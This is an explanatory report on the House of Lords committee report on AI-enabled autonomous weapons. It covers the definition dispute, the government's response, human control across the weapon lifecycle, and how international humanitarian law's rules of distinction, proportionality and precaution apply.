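# "Proceed with Caution": the House of Lords report on human control of AI-enabled weapons and the law of war

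## The inquiry, the report and the dispute over what counts as an autonomous weapon

*Proceed with Caution: Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems* is a report by a special committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK Parliament. The committee published it on 1 December 2023, with 36 conclusions and recommendations for the government, most of them for the Ministry of Defence (MoD). The report covers autonomous weapon systems (AWS), which are, roughly, weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. The exact definition is disputed. The committee wanted the government to adopt one, but the government declined.

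Much of the report concerns international humanitarian law (IHL), also known as the law of armed conflict. IHL governs how the parties to a war may fight, whatever their reasons for fighting, and a large part of it exists to protect civilians. Its duties fall on states and the people who fight for them, so a weapon that picks its own targets raises legal questions.

### The committee and the policy it examined

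The idea for the inquiry came from Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, and the House set up the committee on 31 January 2023, as Computer Weekly reported. Lord Lisvane, who belongs to no party, chaired it. The members included Lord Houghton of Richmond, a former Chief of the Defence Staff who declared interests in several defence companies that use AI; Lord Browne of Ladyton, a Labour peer active in nuclear arms control; and Lord Hamilton of Epsom, a Conservative who had once been responsible for some MoD procurement. The members also included the Bishop of Coventry, Baroness Doocey, Baroness Hodgson of Abinger and Lords Fairfax of Cameron, Grocott, Mitchell and Triesman.

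Hearings began in March 2023. The committee questioned 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023). Drone Wars UK, a campaign group that gave evidence, thought the committee was too close to power because every member came from the political or military establishment. It also said some members seemed to struggle with the technology. Lord Houghton instead criticised some of the expert witnesses, calling them "technical doom-mongers" in the Lords debate on the report on 19 April 2024, according to Hansard (2024), the official record of Parliament.

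The policy under examination dated from June 2022, when the MoD published a Defence AI Strategy together with a statement called "Ambitious, Safe, Responsible". The statement contained ethical principles for military AI and an annex on autonomous weapons. In the annex the MoD ruled out systems that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", its phrase for human judgement whose type and timing vary with the system and the setting. British campaigners, in Article 36's *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"*, welcomed the admission that a line exists and complained that the MoD had not said where it runs. (Article 36 is a campaign group that takes its name from the treaty article on legal reviews of new weapons.)

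The House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee shared the policy's aims, but its summary for the public, *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), concluded that "aspiration has not lived up to reality". Besides its proposals on human control, law, weapons reviews and accountability, the committee asked for an international ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, a procurement system that can handle software and data, annual figures for defence spending on AI, and a more open ethics panel with a wider remit.

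### A scale without a line

The MoD already had a way of grading machines. Its 2022 strategy contains an autonomy spectrum with five steps:

1. Human operated: a person does everything.
2. Operator assistance: the system helps the operator.
3. Task autonomy: the operator starts a pre-set task, and the system carries it out independently.
4. Conditional autonomy: the operator selects an action, and the system performs it under supervision in specified conditions.
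5. Highly autonomous: the system makes independent decisions within goals that humans have defined.

The scale helps describe a machine, but it doesn't define the point at which a machine becomes an autonomous weapon. One weapon can also be on several steps at once. A missile battery might search the sky and classify what it finds without human help, but leave firing to a person.

The committee concluded (conclusion 4) that the lack of an operational definition made it harder for the UK to form policy and participate fully in international talks, and that other states had managed to produce flexible definitions that were not tied to a particular technology. In recommendation 5, it proposed definitions for two categories. "Fully" autonomous systems are those that, "once activated, can identify, select, and engage targets with lethal force", and do so "without further intervention by an operator".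 "Partially" autonomous systems make some decisions for themselves, to a greater or lesser extent, when they carry out "critical functions". The committee's examples of these were identifying, classifying, intercepting and engaging targets.

The committee was asking the government to adopt at home a definition of "fully" autonomous weapons almost identical to one it had already backed in Geneva. In March 2023 the UK had joined the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea in proposing draft articles under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states have negotiated on autonomous weapons. *Written Evidence (AIW0017)*, by Elizabeth Minor of Article 36, quotes the definition from those draft articles.

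### Four test cases

The House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records a shorter definition from Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL. At the committee's first public session, she defined an AWS as a weapon system that "selects and applies force to targets without human intervention". The definition does not require AI. The ICRC is concerned that the user activates such a weapon with a general profile of the target and then does not choose, or even know, exactly what it will strike, where and when.

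A land mine meets the ICRC's definition because nobody intervenes between the laying of the mine and the explosion, and Hinds accepted it as a very rudimentary AWS. Under the committee's wording, whether it counts depends on the meaning of "identify". A pressure plate reacts in the same way to a soldier and to a child, so it seems a stretch to call that identification. If it isn't, the mine is not fully autonomous, and it is hardly partially autonomous either, because it does almost no decision-making.

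Phalanx, an air-defence gun that Lord Hamilton raised, is harder to classify. It is fitted to most of the Royal Navy's major ships, and a crew can operate it by hand or leave it to find and shoot at incoming missiles automatically. The ICRC counts such systems as AWS. In automatic mode Phalanx also seems to meet the committee's definition of fully autonomous, except that the definition refers to "lethal force" and it is unclear whether destroying a missile, its usual target, counts. Minor wanted "lethal" removed for a related reason, that death is a possible outcome of using any weapon and so does not distinguish one kind from another. She defines an AWS as a system that gathers information through sensors, checks it against a stored target profile and applies force if the two match, without a person having set the specific place and time. Phalanx plainly meets that definition. If "lethal"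 were removed from the committee's definition, it would also be difficult to see how ministers could keep saying that the UK has no fully autonomous weapons.

The word "can" in the committee's definition creates a second difficulty. A Phalanx gun can fire by itself even if its crew always fires it by hand, so the definition, read literally, covers the gun in either mode.

Most people picture an autonomous weapon as a drone that flies out to find and attack tanks, and such a drone meets all of these definitions. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) reports that a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, reportedly the first documented civilian deaths in Ukraine from a weapon with no human involvement. If an operator has to approve each strike, the drone counts as only partially autonomous, at least on paper.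 Tsvetelina Van Benthem, an international lawyer at Oxford, warned the committee about the word "intervention", because some states would not count a person who just clicks through whatever the machine proposes and would still call the drone autonomous.

Daragh Murray, a law lecturer at Queen Mary University of London, gave the remaining example. Software sifts intelligence and identifies a target, planners select it for attack, and an ordinary fighter jet carries out the strike. This is not a fully autonomous weapon, because a pilot flies the jet and fires. Whether it is partially autonomous depends on what counts as part of the "system". Identification is on the committee's list of critical functions, so the software, the planners' database and the jet might together qualify. If the weapon system is only the jet and its bombs, the software falls outside the definition. Hinds placed it outside,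 because the ICRC distinguishes software that informs a human decision from a machine that takes over selecting and attacking the target.

Much military AI now works this way. Cole and Wilkinson describe a US strike on a school in the Iran war that allegedly relied on out-of-date data. An AI algorithm reportedly identified the target, and human oversight failed to catch the mistake. If that account is right, the use of AI in targeting endangered civilians even though nothing resembling an autonomous weapon was involved.

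### Whether to start from a definition

Murray and Noam Lubell, a professor of law at the University of Essex, concluded that a definition was the wrong place to begin. Murray worried that definitions draw attention to the sensational machine that goes off and kills by itself, which he considered a very small part of the field. Lubell objected that most definitions would include weapons that armed forces have used since the 1980s, such as radar-homing missiles. He also said that they stress autonomy when AI is the real source of concern, since a land mine is autonomous without using AI, while a closely supervised AI system can raise all the hard problems. He added that autonomy belongs to particular functions rather than whole weapons, and that the technology moves so quickly that a fixed definition would soon leave some systems out. He preferred to clarify the rules for every system involved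 in targeting, whatever its label.

Lord Browne was not persuaded. He said that the committee's members were legislators and that the US Department of Defense, NATO, Human Rights Watch and the ICRC all had definitions, and he asked where Parliament would start if not with a definition. The Bishop of Coventry then asked whether lawmakers need an agreed definition at all. Lubell conceded that a new treaty on a particular category of weapons would certainly have to define that category.

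So the two sides were closer than they sounded, because general rules on targeting can work without a definition of AWS, but a ban needs one. Hinds also answered the complaint about old weapons. The ICRC uses its broad definition to decide what needs regulating, but proposes prohibiting only weapons whose effects people cannot predict and control, and weapons for use against people. A naval gun can therefore count as an AWS without anyone proposing to ban it.

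The UK's own history shows why the choice of words matters. The MoD used to define autonomous weapons as systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Article 36's *Lords AI committee* described systems meeting that definition as science fiction and reported that an earlier Lords committee on AI had also criticised it. Lubell recalled that when the United States and the UK talked about the same systems, one government said it used them under human supervision and the other said it did not have them and never would.

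The MoD later dropped that definition without replacing it. General Sir Chris Deverell, a former head of Joint Forces Command, thought this odd. In the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) of 22 June, he argued that if the UK has a policy of not having autonomous weapons, it needs to say what they are, even if the wording changes later. This is the strongest argument for the committee's side. Deverell added that a definition also establishes what is not an AWS, which stops opposition to such weapons from turning into opposition to all military AI. He defined an AWS as a combination of hardware and software that detects, analyses and engages targets "without direct human control over the individual targeting decisions". Lubell's objections do not really answer Deverell, because they are reasons against building the law around a definition, and Deverell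 only wanted ministers to explain a promise they had already made.

He suspected that the reluctance came partly from a wish not to contradict Washington. Tom Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, proposed aligning with the Pentagon's definition. That might not have fully settled the matter, since by July 2026 Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, was describing the same disagreement in the United States over what the term means.

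### The refusal

During the inquiry, the MoD said it was cautious about adopting a definition because terms like AWS had taken on meanings beyond the literal one, and because a narrow definition could quickly go out of date and hinder international talks. In February 2024, the UK Government (2024) said in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* that it respected the committee's argument but disagreed with it, and that it did not intend to adopt an official definition "at this time".

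The government's main objection to an official definition was now strategic. It argued that campaigners and some states treat any such definition as the first step towards a treaty banning certain systems, and that such a treaty would threaten British defence interests while Russia was at war in Ukraine. It said adversaries would use the treaty to hold back responsible countries and ignore it themselves, and that IHL already prohibited the conduct that worried the committee. The government also objected to the wording of the proposed definitions. It said they were based on what a system could do at one stage of its existence and left out the controls that people apply at other stages, so a weapon that never acts autonomously in practice might still fall under a ban.

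This last objection seems to have some force, given the hand-fired Phalanx, but a definition could probably meet it by referring to the mode in which a force actually uses the weapon. The fear of a ban is harder to assess. The government conceded that the committee did not intend its definition to lead to one. Elsewhere in the same reply, it cited its co-sponsorship of the 2023 draft articles, which contain a nearly identical definition, as evidence of its constructive work abroad.

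Peers debated the matter again on 19 April 2024. Lord Lisvane gave the government's reply "two cheers" and pressed again for a definition, and Lord Browne called the whole affair "somewhat Kafkaesque". But Earl Attlee, a Conservative who had not sat on the committee, feared that a definition would leave out unforeseen developments, and Lord Stevens of Birmingham wanted the Royal Navy to proceed with speed. The Earl of Minto, answering for the MoD, said that a definition would not make the use of these weapons any more lawful and that states with no respect for the law could exploit it. He assured the House that the UK does not possess fully autonomous weapons systems and has no intention of developing them, but he did not define the term, so peers could not test the assurance.

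### Since July 2024

Baroness Anderson of Stoke-on-Trent, speaking for the Labour opposition, said in the same debate that defence is "rarely an ideal area for ambiguity". She wanted Britain and its key allies to agree on at least a broad concept of AWS, and asked whether the government would accept an agreed framework if it found a definition unhelpful. Labour took office three months later and, as far as the public record shows, had not adopted a national definition by late 2026.

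UK ministers have instead pointed to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). When Lord Browne asked about an international treaty in October 2024, the defence minister Lord Coaker replied that discussions take place in the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts, according to UK Defence Journal's *UK commited to global discussion on autonomous weapons*. The UK delegation (2025) backed the group's draft "rolling text" as the best basis for further work, including on how to characterise autonomous weapons.

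The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), which gives the position on 18 December of that year, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. This may be the closest thing to a definition that Britain now accepts. The group works by consensus, so the UK has at least not blocked the wording, which closely resembles the definition that ministers turned down in 2024. But no part of the text is final until all of it is. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the CCW's review conference in November 2026 then ended without launching treaty negotiations.

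Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister over the summer of 2026 and Wes Streeting became the third defence secretary of the year, according to Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026). The new leadership has brought no visible movement either. Funding is moving faster. The Defence Investment Plan, which the government released that summer, allocates more than $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030, according to Cole and Wilkinson.

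## Human control from design to deployment

Ministers refused to define autonomous weapons, but they accepted nearly everything the committee asked for on human control. Recommendation 11, the central request, asks the government to build human control into every stage of a weapon's lifecycle, from design to deployment, and above all into the choice and attack of targets. Lord Clement-Jones told peers in April 2024 that the government had committed to human control at every stage, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024).

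That commitment is hard to check, for reasons the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee gave in conclusion 10. Whether people have enough control over a weapon depends on how complex and how transparent it is, on its operator's training, and on where, when and for how long a force deploys it. These factors interact, so a simple weapon that a badly trained crew leaves running for a week may be under less control than a complicated one that experts use for ten minutes. The committee accepted that it is difficult to set a minimum level of human involvement, but still wanted the MoD to try, from the design of a system onwards.

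### Control and involvement

Many states and campaigners use the standard of "meaningful human control", which requires people to keep real control over the use of force. The MoD has its own phrase, "context-appropriate human involvement", which is weaker because people can be involved in something they do not control. In its reply to the committee, the UK Government described involvement as the means of achieving control. It counted as involvement every point in the lifecycle at which authorised and suitably qualified people use their judgement to influence, direct or limit what a system does. Both a software tester and the person who launches the weapon can therefore contribute to human control.

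Even the stronger phrase, "meaningful human control", has no settled meaning. Tsvetelina Van Benthem set out a range of readings in the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems* (22 June 2023). On the loosest, people exercise meaningful human control when they program the limits of the weapon's action and train the personnel who will use it. Others require that people can explain the system's behaviour throughout its use, or that they confine it to a certain area or period. On the strictest, a person must give direct input before each use of force.

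Suppose the Army has a drone that hunts mobile rocket launchers. Engineers have programmed it to recognise three types of launcher, and its crew has trained on it. The crew sends it over ten square kilometres of open country for two hours, and it attacks any launcher it recognises. The crew does not approve each attack, and the drone provides no explanation for it.

If programming and training are enough for meaningful human control, this drone is under such control, even if the crew sends it over half a country for a month. If control requires limits on area and time, the two-hour flight qualifies and the month-long one presumably doesn't. If control requires explainability, neither flight qualifies, because nobody can find out why the drone classified a particular shape as a launcher. If a person must approve each use of force, the drone doesn't qualify until engineers make it send back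 a picture and wait for a decision.

In the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems* (7 September 2023), James Cartlidge, then the minister for defence procurement, gave the best clue to what the MoD means by context-appropriate human involvement. He said that the Phalanx naval gun meets this standard because it operates only if the commanding officer judges that a threat justifies switching it on. Paul Lincoln, the MoD's Second Permanent Secretary, added that people had also programmed the scenarios in which the gun operates. Cartlidge applied similar reasoning to anti-tank mines because people design them for a specific purpose. He said that a weapon that could switch itself on and engage by itself would be fully autonomous.

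This puts the MoD near the permissive end of Van Benthem's range. The imagined drone would seem to meet the MoD's standard, because people programmed it and a commander launched it. That standard also makes the assurance that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons easy to keep, since people activate nearly all weapons.

The MoD's wide view has some merit. A person who approves every strike has little control if engineers trained the software on the wrong images, so it makes sense to look for control long before the moment of attack. The view becomes a problem when early decisions are used as a substitute for later ones. One witness, in a UK Parliament transcript, said the essential agency lay with the commander in the field and whoever had allowed the machines to be used, a much narrower group than everyone who worked on the system.

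Another witness, also in a UK Parliament transcript, was very interested in the MoD's phrase and thought it might catch on, but said it would help to work through what it means. Article 36 (2023) wanted the government to answer specific policy questions about what the phrase should entail. The criticism seems right, because an officer can learn from the phrase that the amount of human involvement should suit the circumstances, which nobody disputes, but not how much is enough in any of them.

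### A ship and a city

The government gave one example of how the level of autonomy should depend on context. It wrote that an engagement at sea, or the use of a high-speed defensive air system, might warrant more autonomy than would be appropriate in a complex urban environment.

The crew of a warship under missile attack may have seconds to respond. An incoming missile resembles little else because it is small, fast and heading for the ship, and in open water there may be no civilians nearby. Lord Houghton thought that a system used purely for a ship's self-defence, in an obvious battle, could have almost full autonomy. The captain can decide in advance what the system may shoot at, and that decision will probably still be sound when the missile arrives.

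Jurriaan van Diggelen, who leads research on human-machine teaming at the Netherlands Organisation for Applied Scientific Research, described "prior control" in the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems* (25 May 2023). People think through the events that might occur, tell the machine what to do in each case, and then let it operate. They therefore make their decisions earlier, when they have more time to think. This works only if they can foresee how the situation may unfold and how the machine will behave in it.

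In a city, commanders usually can't predict what will be at the target when the weapon hits. A lorry may carry ammunition in the morning and bread in the afternoon, and a family may walk into a street that was empty when the commander approved the attack. Van Diggelen said a machine should not make moral decisions, which he defined as decisions that affect human values and that people have not planned in advance. A strike in a city is likely to involve such decisions, so it needs a person who can check again shortly before the weapon hits.

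Lord Fairfax asked whether defensive AI systems might be more acceptable than offensive ones. Lincoln warned against a simple division between the two. His caution was reasonable. A defensive gun on a ship in a busy port, with airliners overhead, raises some of the same problems as using weapons in a city, because civilians are nearby. An attack on a lone warship in mid-ocean raises few of those problems, even though it is offensive.

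### What people decide at each stage

In February 2024 the government promised a rulebook that would turn its principles into procedures. The Ministry of Defence (MoD) released the public version, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), that November. It is also known as JSP 936, a Joint Service Publication, which sets policy for the whole of defence. It applies to all MoD staff, from the first idea for a system to its disposal, and separates what they "must" do from what they "should" do. It covers software that recognises objects in surveillance images or helps commanders choose a course of action, so the rules apply to targeting software even when it doesn't meet definitions of an autonomous weapon.

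The earliest decisions concern training data, the examples from which a system learns. Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes, deputy commander of UK Strategic Command, gave the committee the example of software learning to recognise an enemy tank. If most of the pictures show tanks against dark green European countryside, the software may miss the same tank in a desert. Developers can add synthetic data, which are artificial images of the tank against other backgrounds. Lord Browne objected that the people and AI models that create such images bring their own biases, and the general agreed that bias cannot be completely eliminated. Lincoln said that pictures of civilian vehicles also help a system learn not to mistake them for military ones.

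The committee observed in conclusion 6 that real-world data for training autonomous weapons is scarce and often poor, and that a company selling a ready-made model may not let anyone inspect how it was made. In recommendation 7, it therefore asked for money, data-sharing with allies, continuous audits and, where appropriate, independent certification of datasets. The government pointed to data-sharing work with allies and said it would "examine options" for making suppliers open up their models, but it made no specific promise of independent certification. The MoD's later rules are stricter about data inside a project, where developers must keep separate sets for training, for testing and for verification by a different team, and must record where all the data came from. The rules are weaker on access to a supplier's data and algorithms, which contracts only "should consider".

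**Testing.** The committee conceded that it may be impossible to test an autonomous weapon against every scenario it could meet (conclusion 8). Lord Hamilton suspected that only a war would show whether such systems work as intended. The committee asked for standards in areas including data quality, the interaction between people and machines, and resilience (recommendation 9).

The MoD's answer relies on the operational design domain, the set of conditions a system is built for. For the imagined drone, this might be daylight, open country and three types of launcher. Testers must show that the system works throughout these conditions, including at their limits, and that it behaves safely outside them. The MoD admits that individual decisions by a machine-learning system can be difficult or impossible to explain, and it relies on measured performance instead. This choice is defensible and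 common in engineering, but it means the MoD does not accept the reading of meaningful human control that requires every decision to be explainable. It also sets no general figure for how reliable a weapon must be. The people responsible for each project must judge whether the evidence is strong enough for the risk, and they must not adopt AI where the uncertainty is too great.

Recommendation 12 is that personnel should know enough about how a system works, and about its limits, to have the "confidence and capacity" to override it. The government agreed, with what it called a slight qualification, that operators are unlikely to need the technical knowledge of a software engineer and that what counts as sufficient will vary with the system. This is reasonable as long as operators know how their own system tends to fail. The drone's crew needs to know that the drone confuses launchers with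 timber lorries in fog, even if they don't understand neural networks.

The government also said it was exploring a distinct trade of "AI-enabled military operator", possibly with licences and regular recertification. It had accepted that operators need sufficient knowledge, but when the MoD published its rules in late 2024, it acknowledged that it had not set competency profiles for any AI-specific role. Even a knowledgeable operator may be unable to override a system. Dame Muffy Calder, a computer scientist at the University of Glasgow, reminded the committee that the communications link to a remote system may lag or fail, and a crew cannot call off a drone without that link.

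**Limits on the mission.** Before launch, someone decides which targets the weapon may attack, in what area and for how long. The MoD requires limits on an AI system's behaviour, which may be geographical, temporal or functional, but lets each project decide their size. Duration matters especially because a commander's knowledge of an area goes out of date. The imagined drone is probably still flying over the scene its commander studied ten minutes after launch, but a column of refugees may have moved into the area ten days later.

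Calder distinguished a human "in the loop", who can start or stop particular actions, from a human "on the loop", who oversees the whole system but not each event. Gopal Ramchurn, a professor of AI at the University of Southampton, described a finer scale, in which engineers can program a machine to ask before it acts, to act and then report, or to act without reporting, depending on the risk. This approach is weakest in situations the machine has never met before, because it may misjudge the risk as well as the target. Under the MoD's rules, staff must monitor both the system's performance and its surroundings, in case it is operating outside the conditions it was tested for. If an operational system behaves outside acceptable bounds, they must take it out of use until the right level of management has reviewed it.

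**Afterwards.** Recommendation 11 stops at deployment, but the government's list of controls goes on to after-action reports, investigations and updates. Copinger-Symes said that a debrief follows every mission. The lessons may lead engineers to retrain the software, and then testers have to check its old abilities along with the new ones, because a model can lose a skill while it learns another. (An update may also call for a fresh legal review.)

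### When control exists only on paper

Even with all these steps in place, the human operator may not really make the decision. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation over one's own judgement or other evidence. The Bishop of Coventry admitted to doing this with his satnav. Ramchurn said that drone pilots get tired and come to rely on the machine while the risk is low, and are then unprepared when the risk suddenly rises. Computer Weekly's *AI can never be given control over combat decisions Lords told* reports that witnesses including Laura Nolan, a software engineer who campaigns with Stop Killer Robots, argued that even limited autonomy creates opportunities for this bias.

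Speed makes meaningful human control harder. Ramchurn called it irresponsible to make people take decisions alongside machines that decide in a fraction of a second. An officer who has to approve sixty targets in an hour has a minute for each, and requiring her signature on every target does not give her more time. Her approval would formally satisfy the strictest reading of meaningful human control, but she might have less real influence than a captain who spent an afternoon deciding when Phalanx may fire. That counts against treating final human approval as the best form of control. It doesn't support the permissive reading much either, since the captain's method depends on a predictable setting.

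The MoD's witnesses answered that people without machines make mistakes too. Lincoln described a cold, wet, tired and hungry soldier who would make better decisions with more reliable analysis. General Sir Chris Deverell complained that people often compare new technology with perfection instead of with the present fog of war. He saw human control as a way to catch the machine's errors, and could imagine a weapon accurate enough not to need it. But he said that no such weapon existed and that human control over lethal force was essential for now. Automation bias is also a problem for this argument, because operators get less practice at catching a machine's errors as those errors become rarer.

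Van Diggelen proposed designing the machine to alert its operator when it is uncertain or encounters something absent from its training data, so that the operator learns over time when to step in. Under the MoD's rules, which adopt part of this approach, training should include unusual cases that strain the human-machine team, projects should identify other sources of information that an operator can compare with the AI's advice, and a subject expert should check AI output that supports important or risky decisions. These measures are little use if people have no time to apply them, and the MoD's public rules set no minimum time for a person to consider a target.

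The MoD's process for deciding who must approve a project has a further weakness. Staff must give each use of AI an ethical risk rating. Projects rated minor or moderate stay within the part of defence that runs them, those rated major go to a defence-wide body, and those rated severe or critical go to the Second Permanent Secretary or, exceptionally, to ministers. AI that plays a part in the use of physical force also merits special attention. But the rating measures the risk that would remain if all safeguards worked as intended. If one safeguard is a human who has stopped paying attention, the rating will be too low, and the project may never reach the people who would have asked about that safeguard.

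### British practice since the inquiry

During the inquiry, the MoD had few systems it could apply any of this to. Deverell said in June 2023 that AI's penetration in the MoD was "almost zero", with a lot of "innovation theatre" and very few core programmes. In September, Copinger-Symes said that most of the AI for recognising targets was still in research and development. During the evacuation from Sudan earlier that year, the armed forces had used commercial tools to find civilians and safe places to move them to, rather than to find an enemy.

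The Army and the Submarine Delivery Agency were among the first to try the new rules, according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024). The minutes also record that responsible AI "is not free". In the cover note to the published rules, the MoD called them in many ways an "ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools did not exist yet. Teams that cannot comply have to understand the risk and plan how they will reach compliance.

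The Ministry of Defence (MoD) reported on its progress in *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). By then, each of its major organisations had appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. The MoD still described JSP 936 as its principal policy framework for AI.

The framework partly addresses Article 36's complaint. For every agreed use of a system, the project must now set out where people exercise context-appropriate involvement and who is ultimately accountable, and it must do so again if the use changes. For the imagined drone, a document would have to name who chose the launcher types, who drew the ten-square-kilometre box and who may call the drone back. A planner wanting to send the same drone over a town would have to re-examine all of these arrangements.

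The MoD has not published a minimum standard for human control. It declined to list acceptable and unacceptable systems, arguing that compliance depends on how a system does something rather than what it does. It expects that enough changes could bring almost any concept under meaningful human control. Outsiders also can't easily see how it makes these judgements. *Supporting Resources*, a page accompanying a discussion tool for MoD project teams, lists the toolkit for ethical risk assessment, Part 2 of JSP 936, as unavailable to the general public.

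## Distinction, proportionality and precaution

Ministers rely on international humanitarian law (IHL) to rule out unacceptable weapons. The relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and binds the UK. Distinction, proportionality and precaution matter most for a weapon that selects its own targets, because each requires an attacker to make a judgement.

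### Distinction

Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict always to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. An attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian must presume that they are (Article 50). Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians except while they take a direct part in hostilities. It also forbids indiscriminate attacks, including attacks with a weapon that cannot be directed at a specific military objective. Article 41 protects fighters who have surrendered or whose wounds leave them defenceless. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction, capture or neutralisation would offer a definite military advantage at the time.

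Applying these rules to people often means judging what they intend. Lubell told the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee that most systems could not tell a short soldier with a real gun from a child with a toy one, or a wounded soldier slumped over a rifle from a sniper about to fire. Surrender is no easier to recognise. There is no single agreed way to do it, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), and states disagree even about the white flag, which some read as surrender and others as a request to talk. A civilian who steals weapons from a base stays protected if the motive is money but not if it is to help the enemy, although a camera would record the same theft in both cases.

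Objects are easier to distinguish if they are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and air-defence radars. A utility truck is a lawful target only while it serves a military purpose, and fleeing civilians may be driving the same model nearby. The imagined drone that hunts rocket launchers is therefore easier to use lawfully than one that hunts trucks, as long as it doesn't mistake timber lorries for launchers.

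Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that critics who think autonomous weapons violate this principle have misunderstood it, defined the weapons too broadly and ignored how armed forces develop and deploy them. The argument has some merit. An artillery shell cannot recognise a civilian either, and artillery is still lawful, because the duty to distinguish falls on the gunner. But the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose a particular target, as a gunner normally does, and so has to be confident in advance about everything that might trigger an attack.

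For the same reason, it matters when an attack legally begins, which is disputed. The ICRC argues that each strike is an attack that starts when a person activates the weapon. On this view, the commander must assess every possible strike at that moment, across the whole area and period of operation, and allow for any change she can reasonably foresee. If the attack started only when the drone picked out a launcher, the law would require a judgement when nobody was making one.

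### Proportionality

Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack that may be expected to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57 forbids those who plan attacks from launching one of this kind. An attacker has to forecast both the harm and the advantage and then decide whether the harm is excessive, but the treaty gives no formula for weighing one against the other.

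Lubell said that armed forces already use software to estimate collateral damage but leave the balancing to people, and that he could not yet envisage a machine doing that part. Suppose the software forecasts that a strike on a launcher beside a farmhouse will kill two civilians. A commander could reasonably go ahead if the launcher is about to fire on a crowded town, but probably not if it has broken down and its army is retreating. The estimate is two deaths in both cases, and a drone that carries only a stored profile of the launcher has no information to distinguish them.

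The forecast of harm must include foreseeable indirect effects, such as the deaths of patients when a strike cuts off a hospital's power. The military advantage is also hard to assess, because it depends on what counts as one attack. The UK and some other states assess the advantage of an attack as a whole, not only of its separate parts. The ICRC accepts this for strikes with a common purpose, such as destroying several radars to disable one air-defence system, but wants a separate assessment for each unrelated strike by the same weapon. That limit seems necessary, because without it a commander could justify almost any civilian harm by citing the value of the whole campaign.

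Hinds stressed that an attack's legality depends on the commander's reasoning as well as the result. An attack that turns out to cause excessive harm may still be lawful if a reasonable commander, acting in good faith on the same information, would have launched it. By the same logic, a commander who never weighed the expected harm seems to have broken Article 57 even if nobody died.

### Precaution

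Article 57 requires constant care to spare civilians. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, and take all feasible precautions to choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm. They must warn civilians whom an attack may affect, unless circumstances do not permit. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected or that the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practically possible in the humanitarian and military circumstances.

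Someone can cancel an attack only if they notice a change and have time to act on it. Suppose the drone recognises a launcher, a school bus pulls up two seconds later, and the drone dives two seconds after that. It strikes before the crew has understood the picture. Hinds warned that such speed can prevent operators from stopping an unlawful attack.

The ICRC does not accept speed as an excuse. If attackers could feasibly use another weapon that allows a person to step in, the rule may oblige them to choose it. The ICRC also says that a self-deactivation mechanism does not satisfy the rule by itself.

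Speed can undermine verification even when a person approves every target. The Israeli military used software called Lavender to identify targets in Gaza. According to Parallel Parliament, a committee member in the Lords debate of April 2024 cited reports that each target received 20 seconds' consideration. Whether that meets Article 57 depends on what else was feasible, but 20 seconds seems too short to verify much.

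### Whether the law requires human control

The committee reported "significant concerns" about whether armed forces could use AI-enabled autonomous weapons in compliance with IHL (conclusion 20). It said the government must demonstrate that any such weapons it develops or deploys will operate under enough human control to comply on the battlefield (recommendation 21). The UK Government "wholly" agreed that its weapons must comply, and listed the controls it applies before, during and after their use. It described a process but did not demonstrate compliance, which would have required showing how a commander using a particular weapon in a particular setting could make the judgements that the three rules require.

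Recommendation 21 treats human control as the way to comply with the law, but two witnesses had questioned that link. Van Benthem told the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee in June 2023 that "human control" is not a term in the law of armed conflict. She preferred to work through the law's specific obligations one at a time, as they call for different kinds of judgement, instead of looking for a general requirement that may not exist. Deverell agreed that the absence of meaningful human control does not automatically make a weapon unlawful. He thought a perfectly accurate weapon, if anyone built one, could comply without it.

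Hinds had taken a different view three months earlier, arguing that IHL is directed at people and that nobody can outsource the reasoning it requires. The treaty gives her some support. Article 57(2) is addressed to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and a prohibition that depends on expected harm makes little sense unless someone forms an expectation. On her reading, a machine could produce lawful-looking results without anyone having done what the law requires.

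The two views are closer than they look. Someone would still decide to launch Deverell's perfect weapon and would need good grounds for trusting it in that place at that time. Deciding whether those grounds exist is a human judgement about the attack. Neither view implies that a person must approve every strike.

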